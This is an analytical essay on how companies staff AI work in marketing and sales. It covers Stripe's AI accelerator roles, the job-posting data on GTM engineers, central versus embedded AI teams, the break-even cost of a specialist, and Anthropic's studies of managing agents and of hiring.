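In a 40-hour week, an accelerator supporting 45 marketers has 53 minutes for each, including the time spent building their tools. With 20 marketers, that rises to two hours. Neither is enough to build much for each person, so the program depends on finding tools that many people can reuse.

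This version pays $145,200 to $217,800 a year. In other versions, the group has about 20 marketers. Stripe advertised one of these in Seattle in August 2026 at the same pay, and offers $132,000 to $198,000 for another in Toronto, Chicago or a remote location. Pay therefore seems to depend more on location than on group size.

The version with 25 to 45 marketers requires proficiency with AI development tools such as Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The versions with about 20 marketers only prefer it. All versions require at least five years of professional experience, a record of building AI tools for real work, and evidence that people the candidate has coached changed how they work. None names a programming language or requires a degree, and marketing experience is preferred but not required.

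Stripe judges the accelerator by how many workflows it has permanently transformed and how often marketers start a task with an AI tool. The second measure is rather weak because a marketer who opens Claude before every task would count as a success even if the campaigns got no better. It also gives the accelerator's staff little reason to tell anyone when a task is quicker without AI.

Stripe's *Forward Deployed AI Accelerator, Sales Development* has a better measure, which is how much the accelerator's tools improve the speed and quality of the sales development team's work. The accelerator must provide before-and-after evidence. That evidence can still mislead, for example if a new price list arrives in the same month as the new tool, but it at least concerns the work itself. The job is closer to a builder's, and it requires three years of experience but doesn't require a record of coaching.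 It pays $112,000 to $168,000, about 23% less than the best-paid marketing version. If a tool needs sensitive data or long-term maintenance, the accelerator brings in Stripe's engineering, analytics and operations teams.

An accelerator who is paid $145,200 to $217,800 and coaches 20 marketers costs roughly $7,300 to $10,900 in salary per marketer per year. If an hour of a marketer's time is worth $60, the coaching has to save each marketer about two and a half to three and a half hours a week to cover that salary. With 45 marketers, each has to save little more than an hour and a half a week, even at the top of the pay range. Stripe has not published results that would show whether accelerators save that much time.

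Some employers hire for this work only temporarily. A *Marketing AI Engineer (Full-Time, 4 Month Contract)* builds agentic workflows and holds office hours for colleagues. A *Growth Marketing AI Adoption Specialist (6 Month FT Contract)* reviews the tools that marketers and sales development representatives already use, and builds improvements inside them. A short contract makes sense if colleagues become self-sufficient. Otherwise, the marketing operations team will probably inherit agents that it didn't build.

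### Why the numbers differ

Several companies have analysed postings for GTM engineers, with quite different results. Besides Cargo's analysis, there are Onfire's *The Rise of GTM Engineering, in 3 Charts* (2026), an article by Bloomberry (a seller of job-posting data), and several pages on GTME Pulse (a website about the occupation).

| Source | Postings | Python | SQL | AI | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
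| Cargo | 1,350, April to July 2026 | 40% | 38% | 70% | $159,000 (US) |
| Onfire | 209, published August 2026 | 56% for Python, SQL or JavaScript | 41% | 95% | $160,000 (US), about $75,000 elsewhere |
| Bloomberry | Total not given, mostly 2025 | 38% | 38% | Not given | $127,500 |
| GTME Pulse | 3,342, to early 2026 | 34% | 28% | About 22% | Not compared here |

Between a third and two-fifths of postings mention Python, and SQL, a language for querying databases, is usually about as common.

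The figures for AI differ too much to measure the same thing. Onfire counts any posting that mentions AI, language models or agents, which may include postings where the employer only describes itself as an AI company. GTME Pulse counts AI integration as a skill, and its data are somewhat older. Cargo's 70% is the most useful of the three because it comes from the largest recent sample with a published method. However, a posting can mention AI workflows even if they are only a small part of the job.

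Geography probably explains much of the difference in pay. Cargo and Onfire give medians for American jobs, while Bloomberry doesn't say it excluded other countries, and its postings are older. *Comprehensive GTM Engineer Market Analysis*, on Clay's community forum, covers 2,930 jobs from LinkedIn, Slack and the freelance site Upwork. It gives an average full-time salary of $106,000, but only 26% of its jobs are in the United States. If American jobs pay $160,000 and the rest $75,000, as in Onfire's data, that mix gives an average of about $97,000, close to the reported figure. For an American employer, a median close to $160,000 is the better estimate. In Berlin, Cosuno's *GTM & Growth Engineer* (2026) offers €70,000 to €90,000 for production-level Python and SQL.

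Counts of openings vary even more. *Do you need a GTM engineer?* (Poyar, 2025) found 128 postings for June to August 2025. The forum analysis has 290 for June, and a hiring manager at the payroll company Justworks, writing on longform.social, remembers about 1,400 on LinkedIn around then. Poyar used a database that aggregates job posts, whereas a LinkedIn search can return similar titles and the same job listed in several cities. Cleaning the data also lowers the count considerably. Cargo collected 1,487 postings, had 1,154 left after removing duplicates, and could confirm that 711 were still open.

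### Who does the counting

Much of this data comes from companies that sell tools or data to GTM engineers and their employers. Cargo sells software that GTM engineers build on, and Onfire sells data about potential customers. ZoomInfo, which also sells such data, sponsored the newsletter issue that included Poyar's count.

Clay, a vendor whose software enriches customer data and automates outreach, coined the title around 2023, and GTME Pulse credits Clay's Varun Anand. Clay benefits if employers create a job whose holder will want to buy its software, and Poyar counted more than 120 agencies in its partner directory. But the job extends beyond Clay's product. Onfire found Clay in 66% of the 209 postings it reviewed, but only three named Clay and no other tool.

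Errors also spread from one company's article to the next. Bloomberry reports that job postings rose 205% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Its heading attributes the growth to GTM engineering, but its text describes a combined count of GTM engineers and revenue operations staff. Onfire repeats the 205% as growth in GTM engineer postings alone. The research firm EMARKETER's *FAQ on GTM engineering* also relies on Bloomberry for its list of tools that employers ask for.

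GTME Pulse's *The GTM Engineer Title Is Getting Watered Down* gives an even higher growth figure of 5,205%. That matches a rise from 63 postings to 3,342, so the percentage is high mostly because there were so few postings to begin with.

### How large the occupation is, and where

GTM engineers are a very small part of marketing and sales hiring. In the summer of 2025, Poyar found 128 postings for GTM engineers. For each one, there were 14 in revenue operations, 35 in sales operations and 92 for sales development representatives. GTM engineers therefore made up roughly 0.7% of postings across the four groups, which don't include account executives or most marketers.

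Hiring has grown since then. The manager at Justworks saw the number on LinkedIn more than double, to 3,000, by January 2026. But even if GTM engineer postings had increased tenfold since Poyar's count and sales development representative postings had stayed level, the sales development postings would still outnumber the GTM engineer postings by about nine to one.

Most employers that have a GTM engineer have only one. Chepenko, in *Career Path of GTM Engineers*, examined about 1,200 LinkedIn profiles from May 2026 and found that this was true of 91% of the companies. Clay was the clear exception, with more than 40. (Onfire presents 1,200 as the number of people on LinkedIn with the title, but Chepenko gives it only as the number of profiles in the analysis.)

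Many GTM engineers don't work in the department they serve. Poyar cites an estimate that 45% work at agencies or as consultants, and GTME Pulse puts the share at agencies at 30%. Chepenko found that only 3% to 5% were explicitly fractional, splitting their time between clients, but about 36% worked for companies that mainly sell services. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because an agency's full-time employee is in-house at the agency but outsourced to the client. Perhaps a third of GTM engineers are therefore not embedded AI staff in the sense used here.

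More than a third of the GTM engineer postings in Onfire's data come from software development companies, and firms with 51 to 200 employees account for 30%. Large companies employ GTM engineers too. About a third of the people in Chepenko's sample work for employers with more than 1,000 staff.

About half of Cargo's postings are in the United States, followed by India, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and France. Chepenko found that 44.4% of GTM engineers live in the United States but 70.6% work for companies based there. India has 9.4% of the engineers but 2.7% of the employers, which suggests that American companies hire Indian engineers remotely.

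These counts leave out anyone with a different title. Cargo searched for "GTM engineer" and "GTM engineering", so it would have missed SafetyCulture's *Marketing Engineer* (2026) in Sydney, all of Stripe's accelerators, and most titles in other languages. Startupi's *Engenheiro de Marketing* (2026) reports that the marketing engineer role, which combines building systems with brand strategy, is spreading in the United States and putting pressure on Brazilian marketing chiefs to redesign their teams. The true number of builders and coaches is therefore higher than the number of GTM engineers, although it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

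### A new name for operations work?

Much GTM engineering is revenue operations or marketing operations under a new name. Bloomberry used a language model to list the ten most common responsibilities in postings for each job, and nine of the ten for GTM engineers also appeared in revenue operations postings. It concluded that the jobs are "essentially the same". The main differences were that revenue operations postings put the CRM first and often mentioned sales forecasts, while GTM engineering postings put automation first and had more about finding new customers.

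The comparison somewhat overstates the overlap because its categories are very broad. "Integrate GTM tech stack tools" could mean connecting two programs through a menu or writing and testing the code that connects them. 1Password's on-call engineer and a specialist who configures email software might both fit that category.

Individual listings are consistent with Bloomberry's data, though. RevenueCat's *GTM Operations Manager* (2026) builds, tests and monitors automations, including AI-assisted ones, and improves data enrichment and lead routing. It pays $158,000, almost exactly Cargo's median for a GTM engineer. Operations work can also carry an engineering title. Virtual Vocations' *AI Marketing Engineer* (2026) requires at least ten years in marketing operations and experience with Salesforce, and its duties are mostly managing marketing software, reports and leads.

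Chepenko found that only 14% of GTM engineers with a classifiable previous job came from operations, which suggests that companies aren't just renaming their operations staff. Sales accounted for 23%, marketing, growth and customer success together for 22%, and engineering or data for 18%. Bloomberry looked at 100 profiles and found that the most common route began with a job as a sales development representative, followed by operations. Many of these people apparently automated their own prospecting first and then did the same for the rest of their team.

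So the duties are largely old, but the people doing them and some of the standards are new. Tremendous' *GTM Engineering Manager* (2026) has to introduce code review, version control and procedures for undoing a bad release. Few marketing departments would have asked for these ten years ago, but they become necessary when a faulty automation can email 5,000 customers in an afternoon. Growth in postings for GTM engineers also overstates the growth in jobs, because some of those postings would otherwise have been for operations staff.

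### Finance, legal and human resources

Companies are creating similar jobs outside marketing and sales, though these are much harder to count. Mortgage Professional's *AI enablement officer* (2026) reports that organizations are setting up AI enablement roles to connect the technology with business results. That description would also fit Stripe's accelerators, but an enablement officer may serve a whole company, with finance, legal and human resources sharing one person.

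At Tremendous, which handles gift cards and payouts, the manager of the GTM engineers must agree with a separate AI enablement engineering group on who will look after prototypes long term. Technical staff hired for sales can also end up doing other departments' work. Deepgram's director of GTM engineering is responsible for sales and marketing's side of the systems that meter and bill customers' usage, and works closely with finance.

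The other departments have older equivalents of the operations specialist. Law firms and legal software companies have employed "legal engineers" for years, and human resources and finance departments have specialists who configure payroll and accounting systems. Some of these people may already be building agents without a change of title, as some in sales are. Employers may move more slowly in these departments, since a badly judged sales email does much less harm than an error in the payroll or a contract.

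## Should each department have its own AI staff or share a central team?

Companies organize AI staff in three main ways. A central team can build for the whole company, each department can employ its own people, or a central team can look after security, data and shared tools while specialists in the departments build on them. The mixed arrangement, often called hub-and-spoke, seems best for most companies with large departments. A marketing team of five or ten people will usually do better sharing a specialist, unless it expects that person to bring in new sales.

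Suppose a marketing department wants an agent that reads the questions people asked at a webinar and drafts a follow-up email to each person. With a central team, marketing files a request and waits behind finance and customer support. With embedded AI staff, somebody who helped plan the webinar starts building the agent that afternoon, using whatever customer data they can get. In the mixed arrangement, marketing's specialist still builds the agent, but on a platform the central team runs, with the same access rules, tests and logs as every other agent in the company.

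Some people think all of this is temporary, because tools will soon be good enough for marketers to build agents themselves.

### The case for embedding

Beutler (2026), in *Architecting AI-Native Organizations*, argues for placing AI staff inside departments, based on experience at OpenAI, where he leads a team of engineers who work with large customers. OpenAI's finance and sales chiefs both have engineering leaders working for them. In sales, this began with a seller who built AI tools for personal use. Colleagues started using the tools, and looking after them soon took more time than someone with a full-time sales job had, so OpenAI made that the seller's whole job. It then added an engineer to make the tools reliable, and later a head of innovation to expand the team.

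The seller already knew which tasks wasted the most time and what a good result looked like, while an outside engineer would have had to learn this. *Staffing AI Engineering Teams*, a tianpan.co blog post about software companies, warns that agents designed only by engineers often mishandle unusual cases in sales, finance, law and human resources. For example, a salesperson might know that a customer who buys through a reseller must never get a direct quote, but an engineer could easily miss this if nobody had written it down.

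Embedding AI staff in departments should also help with the adoption of agents. Beutler recommends starting with an agent that only looks things up, then letting it propose actions for a person to approve, and automating only the actions it reliably gets right. T-Mobile wanted to skip the early stages. It had already automated about 60% of its call center's interactions and hoped to automate 75% of the rest. OpenAI persuaded it to go more slowly, because the people who do the job have to check the agent's answers at each stage. They are more willing to check if the tool already helps them, and probably also if the person asking sits nearby.

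According to Beutler's talk, the accounting firm PwC found that OpenAI's finance team was 20% of the size it would expect. The host credits the embedded engineers. But OpenAI's finance staff also have unusually good access to new models and the people who make them, and a fast-growing company's revenue can easily increase faster than its headcount. OpenAI also sells the tools Beutler recommends. The account of how the sales team developed is more useful than the 20% figure.

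### The case for a central team

People who know how to test and secure agents are scarce. A company might be able to hire three of them, but not one for each of twelve departments. Three people on one team can review each other's work and cover for each other during holidays. A lone specialist in marketing has no colleague to do this, and when they leave, the department may have agents that nobody understands. Lone specialists are common, since most companies that have a GTM engineer have only one.

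A central team also avoids duplicate work. According to tianpan.co, fully embedded teams each develop their own way of testing agents and storing prompts, and each handles model upgrades separately. If the AI provider changes how its service works, a company with twelve embedded teams has to warn all twelve instead of one central team. If each department gives its agents their own logins to the CRM, the company has to find and check every login after a security problem.

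A central team can also help keep data consistent. Suppose marketing counts anyone who opened a free account as a customer, and sales counts only those who have paid. Their agents could give the chief executive very different customer numbers even though both followed their instructions. A central team can settle the definition once and make every agent use it.

The consultancy BCG favors a central hub partly because companies struggle to coordinate this work. Business units launch pilots that rarely spread, and legal and security teams write rules that aren't built into the projects. Half of the respondents to BCG's 2026 survey said their companies lacked clear governance for managing teams of people and AI. This shows that companies need rules, but not that a central team would write good ones. BCG also sells advice on such reorganizations.

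The main weakness of a central team is that departments have to wait for it. The team can keep up while the company has only a few agents. Once every department wants several, people get tired of waiting and connect to an AI provider on their own. The central team then no longer knows what agents the company has, which is the security problem that strict central control is supposed to prevent.

### How the mixed arrangement divides the work

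Beutler says the same person should not be responsible for both changing how a department works and enforcing the rules, because one tends to take priority over the other. A marketing chief whose bonus depends on new leads has good reason to approve marketing's agents quickly. A security chief, who gets no credit for extra leads but heavy blame for a leak, will tend to reject them. Beutler would make central IT responsible for the rules and shared tools, and department heads responsible for results in their own areas.

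OpenAI also kept a central check on hiring. Its engineers were unhappy that the sales department wanted to employ an engineer directly, so they interviewed the first candidate themselves to make sure the person met their standard and belonged on the same pay scale. Few sales managers can tell whether a tool's code is safe, though they may be good at judging whether the tool is useful.

Companies still have to decide who fixes what. If the webinar agent quotes last year's price because marketing never updated the price list, marketing should fix it. If the price list is right but the connection to the CRM returns old records, the central team should. If the teams haven't agreed on this in advance, each can spend a day assuming the other is working on the problem.

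The central team can also lose track of what departments need and build elegant tools that nobody uses. Making it jointly responsible for at least one live product, as tianpan.co suggests, seems sensible. If the central team helps run the webinar agent, for example, it will fairly quickly notice the delay caused by its own three-week approval process.

### Data scientists and unofficial software

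Companies had much the same argument about data scientists. *Centralized v. Decentralized AI Governance*, from the newsletter codemeetscreed, reports that Airbnb began with a fully centralized data science team and later moved to a mix of central and embedded staff. At Uber, a central platform served teams that used machine learning. According to saurav-yirifi's online guide to AI team structures, the teams working on arrival times and rider incentives had to wait until the platform could meet their needs. Meta has a central group that standardizes data tools, which its businesses then use in their own ways.

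These examples fit the theory well, but they are secondhand accounts of large technology companies with far more engineers than most firms have. Agents also differ from much of data science. A manager often reads a data scientist's analysis before acting on it, whereas an agent may email customers directly. The case for central security rules is therefore stronger for agents than it was for data science, and local knowledge is also more valuable because fewer people see a mistake before it reaches a customer.

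Once companies could rent software by the month, a marketing manager could buy an email program with a company credit card and start using it the same day. Software that employees buy or build without the IT department's knowledge is usually called shadow IT. It often solved a real problem quickly, but it also scattered customer lists across programs, and former employees sometimes kept their access.

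Many companies responded by dividing the work rather than banning the software. IT took over logins, security reviews and large contracts, while marketing kept people who knew how to run its programs, under titles such as marketing technologist or marketing operations specialist. This division looks a lot like the mixed arrangement. Marketing software has become much easier to use, but companies still employ people to run it, which is a reason to expect departments to keep some technical staff.

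Departments that build their own agents could repeat the less successful part of this history. codemeetscreed describes a marketing team that builds a good content production system and a sales development team that builds a good prospecting tool, without connecting the two. Each team saves time, but marketing doesn't learn which articles brought in the companies that sales is now researching.

### What Anthropic's customers told it

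Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, describes how companies are handling this, based on 66 anonymous interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) explains that these were American business customers, ranging from AI startups to century-old firms, and that they included manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and publishers. The researchers chose the companies for their variety and did not try to represent the whole economy.

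The study covers three patterns: top-down automation, bottom-up experimentation, and reorganization around AI. MIT IPC's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of more than twenty companies, also compares top-down with bottom-up implementation.

In top-down automation, managers choose a process to automate, but they need help from the people whose work they are automating. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, describes a company that introduced an AI tool for approving documents. The company hoped to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, but others still take more than ten, and managers have considered offering gift cards to speed them up. An employee at one of the companies compared helping with such a project to building their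 own coffin.

A specialist who sits with the reviewers may hear about the problem sooner than a central team would. But neither can solve it alone, because the reviewers have little reason to help if success means more work or fewer jobs.

With bottom-up experimentation, by contrast, employees are keen, but the company doesn't always know what they are doing or benefit from it. Faisal reports that the researchers could categorize about 100 examples of software that people had built with AI. Around 80% automated work previously done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20% replaced existing software. The builders included employees in sales, operations and finance.

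Somebody then has to maintain all this. According to Huxiu, the operations director of a large law firm wanted to build a recruitment dashboard but gave up after comparing the upkeep with a ready-made product that cost $30 to $100 a month. That was very likely the right decision, because two hours of repairs a month at $60 an hour would cost $120, more than the most expensive subscription.

Enthusiasts can also create work for other people. At one company, employees sent the IT team seven-page instructions written by AI. Others keep useful methods to themselves. A law firm assistant whose AI-drafted letters impressed two partners refused to share the technique. An executive found that employees were reluctant to say AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. A coach in the department is more likely than a central team to hear about such methods,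 provided employees don't expect to lose the time they saved.

Companies that reorganized around AI changed people's jobs as well as their tools. Some had one person find leads, sell to large customers and look after those customers once they had bought. Others merged product management, design, programming and testing. A construction firm had an agent collect progress reports from its sites each day, and its project managers used the time this saved to talk to clients about more important problems.

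The combined sales job makes it harder to give each department its own AI staff. If one person does the work of a sales development representative, an account executive and a customer success manager, an AI specialist who serves only one of those groups will see just part of the process. It would make more sense to assign the specialist to everyone who deals with a certain kind of customer, even if they work in different departments.

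Some of the companies also set up shared data stores and secure places to run software, so that sales and operations staff could query business data and build their own tools. This is close to the mixed arrangement, except that ordinary employees build the tools. Sharing data this way also avoids some problems that other interviewees described. One chief investment officer found that AI-generated financial forecasts relied on outdated assumptions, which is less likely when everybody uses the same current data.

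The uses of AI that interviewees rated most valuable often came with larger changes to workflows and roles, but the study can't show that the reorganization caused the value. A company may be more willing to reorganize when a tool already works well, and a manager who has just redesigned a department has a strong incentive to say it was worthwhile.

Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described laying people off because automation had eliminated their positions. But ten companies, about 17% of the sample, hired more, mainly to roll out the tools (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). This suggests that demand for people who introduce AI extends beyond companies like Stripe and OpenAI, though the ten may well have put some of these people in central teams.

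The sample would not include companies that tried Claude and gave it up, so the study probably makes AI look more useful than it is for the average firm. At least 50 of the 58 companies gave only one interview, so most of the company accounts rely on one person's opinion. A manager may not know about the tools employees hide, and an employee may not know the hiring plan. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in hearing about few layoffs. But anonymity made it easier for people to complain, and many clearly did. The study is good evidence that these problems and arrangements exist, but poor evidence of how common they are.

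### What the surveys add

The surveys have larger samples but much less detail. *How Fortune 500 Companies Structure AI Centers of Excellence*, from stateofai.pages.dev, cites a 2025 IBM survey of more than 600 chief AI officers. Companies with central or hub-and-spoke teams reported a 36% higher return on their AI spending than companies with decentralized ones (for example, a return of 13.6% instead of 10%).

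This is some evidence against leaving departments entirely to themselves, but it can't help a company choose between a central team and a mixed one, because the figure combines the two. The respondents are also far from neutral, since a chief AI officer is likely to run the central team. And departments that work alone may not report their savings, which would make decentralized companies look worse than they are.

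The same source says that 26% of organizations had a chief AI officer in 2025, up from 11% in 2023. Companies are therefore adding central leadership while also advertising for AI staff in departments, as one would expect if many were moving towards a mixed arrangement. tianpan.co and saurav-yirifi both say that most organizations end up with a mixed arrangement, but neither gives a count.

Many companies may not have settled on any arrangement yet. In Bain's *How Technology Operating Models Are Evolving for AI* (2026), 81% of respondents had moved past pilots, but only about 12% had made AI part of their core processes. A company with a few AI tools can rely on informal help from an enthusiastic colleague, but that becomes riskier when the tools handle customers' orders every day.

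### When a department can afford its own specialist

Suppose a specialist earns $180,000 and serves 35 marketers, which is near the middle of the ranges in Stripe's listing for its larger groups. That comes to about $5,140 per marketer a year. The share of working time that the specialist has to save is:

share of time = specialist's annual cost ÷ (number of marketers × annual cost of a marketer)

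If a marketer's time costs $60 an hour, a 2,000-hour year costs $120,000. The specialist then has to save each marketer 4.3% of their time, or about 1 hour and 43 minutes in a 40-hour week.

Whatever the size of the team, a specialist who costs $180,000 has to save as much work as one and a half marketers do, if each marketer costs $120,000. That is about 4% of the work of a team of 35 marketers, but 30% of the work of a team of five.

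| Marketers served | Cost per marketer at $180,000 | Time to save if pay is $130,000 | Time to save if pay is $180,000 | Time to save if pay is $220,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $36,000 | 21.7% | 30.0% (12 hours a week) | 36.7% |
| 10 | $18,000 | 10.8% | 15.0% (6 hours) | 18.3% |
| 20 | $9,000 | 5.4% | 7.5% (3 hours) | 9.2% |
| 35 | $5,140 | 3.1% | 4.3% (1.7 hours) | 5.2% |
| 50 | $3,600 | 2.2% | 3.0% (1.2 hours) | 3.7% |

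These figures are too low for a real budget because they count only the specialist's salary. Benefits, payroll taxes and equipment might add 30%, and AI tools might cost another $100 a month for each marketer. With 35 marketers, the cost per marketer rises to about $7,890, and the required time saving rises to 6.6%. If marketers put only half of the saved time into useful work, the specialist has to save them 13.1% of their time, or more than five hours a week. The dog walkers' ten hours would cover that if they told their employer, but I would not assume that most marketers can save so much.

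A team of five could share a specialist with other departments. If it paid a seventh of the salary for a seventh of the specialist's time, the cost would fall back to $5,140 per marketer, but the team would get less than six hours of help a week. The team could instead hire a specialist for four months at the same rate of pay. This would cost $60,000, or $12,000 per marketer, and would have to save each marketer 10% of their time over the first year to break even. If the tool the specialist built kept working for a second year, the annual cost would halve, not counting repairs.

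The break-even team size depends on how much time a company thinks it can save and put to use. Counting only salaries, a $180,000 specialist breaks even with 30 marketers if the team saves 5% of its time, or with 15 if it saves 10%. Most marketing teams with fewer than about 15 people should probably share a central AI team, while a dedicated specialist is fairly easy to justify for teams of more than 30.

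Small software companies still hire GTM engineers, which can make sense if the engineer increases sales enough to cover the salary. A company that keeps 75 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after the cost of serving the customer needs $240,000 in additional sales to cover a $180,000 salary. At $20,000 per customer, that is 12 additional customers a year, however few marketers the company employs. It is hard to show that those 12 customers would not have bought anyway.

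### Are these jobs temporary?

Beutler expects tools to take over much of the engineer's work. He says that building a good agent now takes someone who knows the job, someone who knows AI and often a software engineer to connect the agent to company systems. OpenAI wants to replace much of that with a product that lets people build agents without code and includes tests, security controls and data connections. Stripe's coaching program and some employers' short contracts are consistent with this expectation.

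According to tianpan.co, sorting customer messages by topic or judging their tone used to require a machine learning specialist, but an ordinary software engineer can now do it with a language model. The specialists moved on to harder problems. Similarly, if marketers can build their own webinar agents in two years, a company won't need to pay someone $180,000 to do it for them.

But if agents are easier to build, there will be more of them, and each one needs an owner. Somebody has to notice when the price list changes, decide whether the agent may see customers' contracts, and switch it off if its author leaves. The law firm director abandoned the recruitment dashboard because of upkeep, and agents need upkeep however easy they are to build. A no-code platform with good central controls would reduce this work, but the company would still need people to run it.

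OpenAI's sales department doesn't fit easily with the view that departments need their own AI staff only temporarily. Its employees have some of the best tools available, yet over a couple of years its AI staff grew from one seller with a side project into a team with an engineering leader. This growth may be a passing stage, since someone has to build the first version of everything. It could also mean that better tools make more projects worth doing, in which case the department will keep finding work for its engineers.

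Coaching looks more temporary than building, because a marketer who has learned to use an agent doesn't need to learn it again every year. Departments will need some coaches again when new models come out, but probably not one for every 20 marketers. Departments whose agents deal directly with customers are more likely to keep a technical person, perhaps under the old title of marketing operations or revenue operations specialist.

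## What does managing agents involve, and how much time does it take?

Managing agents means deciding what they should do, telling them how, checking the results and fixing what goes wrong. Marketers and salespeople will do much of this themselves, even when a specialist built the agents. The best figures come from Anthropic, where about 22% of employees' conversations with Claude in spring 2026 were about managing agents, up from 10% the previous autumn. These are shares of conversations rather than of working time, and a marketing department at an ordinary company probably does much less agent management.

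### From delegating a task to retiring the agent

Suppose a software company has 50,000 small customers on annual contracts, so roughly 1,000 come up for renewal each week. The sales manager wants an agent to write to each customer before the renewal date.

The manager first has to decide which part of the job to hand over. In an article by Kulp (2026), *How the CRO job is changing in the agentic AI era*, Christopher Shutts, a group vice president at the software company ServiceNow, says that selling consists largely of small activities, such as sending a relevant case study or moving a deal up a stage, and that these suit agents well. Sending a renewal reminder is also a small activity, so an agent can do it, but the manager might still rely on staff to persuade a customer not to leave. Managers make much the same choice when they delegate to a human assistant, except that they sometimes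 give the assistant a hard task to learn from. An agent that handles a negotiation badly will probably handle the next one just as badly unless somebody changes its instructions.

The manager next writes the agent's instructions. A new employee would probably realize that a customer with an unresolved complaint shouldn't get a cheerful renewal email, or would at least ask. For an agent, the manager has to write that rule down and define what counts as unresolved. This is more like drafting a company policy than briefing a colleague, because one badly worded sentence can affect 1,000 customers in the first week.

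The agent also needs access to contract dates and past emails, but it doesn't need permission to change prices. Matt Overman, chief revenue officer (CRO, the executive responsible for sales) at Identity Digital, told Kulp that the company is connecting its data to AI tools step by step to avoid the trouble full access might cause. Managers limit what employees can see too, but they also rely on employees' common sense and wish to keep their jobs. Agents have no job to lose, so they need tighter permissions.

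Reviewing agents' drafts differs from ordinary supervision. A manager learns over a few months which employees are careful, and checks them less. This works less well with agents, because a new model or an edited prompt can change their behavior overnight. Agents' mistakes are also harder to spot, because an agent can quote the wrong renewal price in a well-written email, without the other signs of haste that a careless employee's email often has. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

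Some replies will need a person, but an agent may not distinguish the urgent ones. For example, it may present a customer's news that a competitor has just bought their firm in the same way as a request for a different invoice format. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compares agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. A human assistant usually knows what the boss is doing and can judge whether to interrupt. Hochstein cites a paper from more than twenty years ago in which Klein and colleagues argued that an automated teammate needs a model of the people it works with. Until agents are better at this, the manager has to write rules for what counts as urgent.

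An agent's results are easier to measure than a person's, because the manager can try two versions of the agent on random halves of the customer list. Few salespeople would like to be tested this way, and employees can resent even much milder measurement. Huxiu reports that supervisors at some of Anthropic's customers use AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask employees, in real time, why they have slowed down.

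Finally, somebody has to revise the agent or switch it off when the work changes. If the company moves its small customers to monthly contracts, the renewal emails become pointless, but the agent will keep sending them. An employee would soon point this out. With an agent, a review date in the manager's calendar is an easy precaution. Retiring an agent is simpler than dismissing an employee, but somebody must still remove its logins and decide who answers the customers who are still replying to it.

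### What Anthropic measured

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied how this kind of work has spread among the company's staff. They interviewed 17 employees and used employment records, AI usage logs, output measures, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job candidates. They think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers because it has rebuilt so much of its work around AI.

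By August 2026, agents that employees at Anthropic directed themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the company's research organization, the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The researchers added up the time that agents spent generating text and using tools, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. They counted helper agents separately, so if a marketer asks an agent to study ten competitors and it starts ten helpers that each run for an hour, that adds ten hours. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), rightly warns that six times the hours doesn't mean six times the output. For example, a slower model would raise the ratio without increasing output.

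To measure management work, the researchers ran an automatic classifier on a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries of employees' chats with Claude. It labeled a chat "meta-work" if it was about tasks such as writing reusable instructions, planning or reviewing work for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, or documenting how to work. The share of chats labeled meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

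The 22% is a share of chats, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which retells a Guardian article, describes it as a share of employees' time. If a salesperson spends ten hours a week in Claude sessions of roughly equal length, 22% of those sessions would take about 2.2 hours, or 5.5% of a 40-hour week. But the classifier probably misses a lot of supervision. When a salesperson corrects an email that an agent drafted, they are checking the agent's work, but the chat would presumably count as ordinary work because it is about the email. The true share of time could therefore be well below 22% or above it.

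IT之家's *Anthropic报告* (2026) reports that in the April 2026 staff survey, 27% mentioned being more productive and 20% said they had gone from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude. The 20% is a share of answers to an open question about how AI had changed people's days, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Some of those who wrote about something else may well have been managing agents too.

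The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase is due to the company tripling in size, but it was 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, takes this as a sign that people now spend more of their time coordinating and making decisions.

The same article describes a team that used to write short text for Anthropic's products, including the greetings on Claude's website. In spring 2026 the team started using AI to write it, then moved on to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its output. This is probably the study's clearest example of a marketing-like job turning into agent management. This path may be uncommon, since few companies need many people to write prompts. More broadly, Anthropic employees with at least a year at the company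 were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

### Sales and hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic's sales representatives are closing more deals each, and Wilmers and colleagues found that output rose as the same employees adopted new AI tools. Interviews suggest how this might happen in sales. In 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, one account executive estimates that Claude has automated about 20% of their routine work, such as drafting emails and updating the CRM. Another interviewee says the time saved allows 30% more customer meetings. A third, quoted by 爱范儿, spent three or four hours building a dashboard that connected several sales tools, a task that had previously been far beyond their abilities.

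The study's best-known finding is that junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical employees. Anthropic still hired more technical people than before, but mostly experienced ones. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

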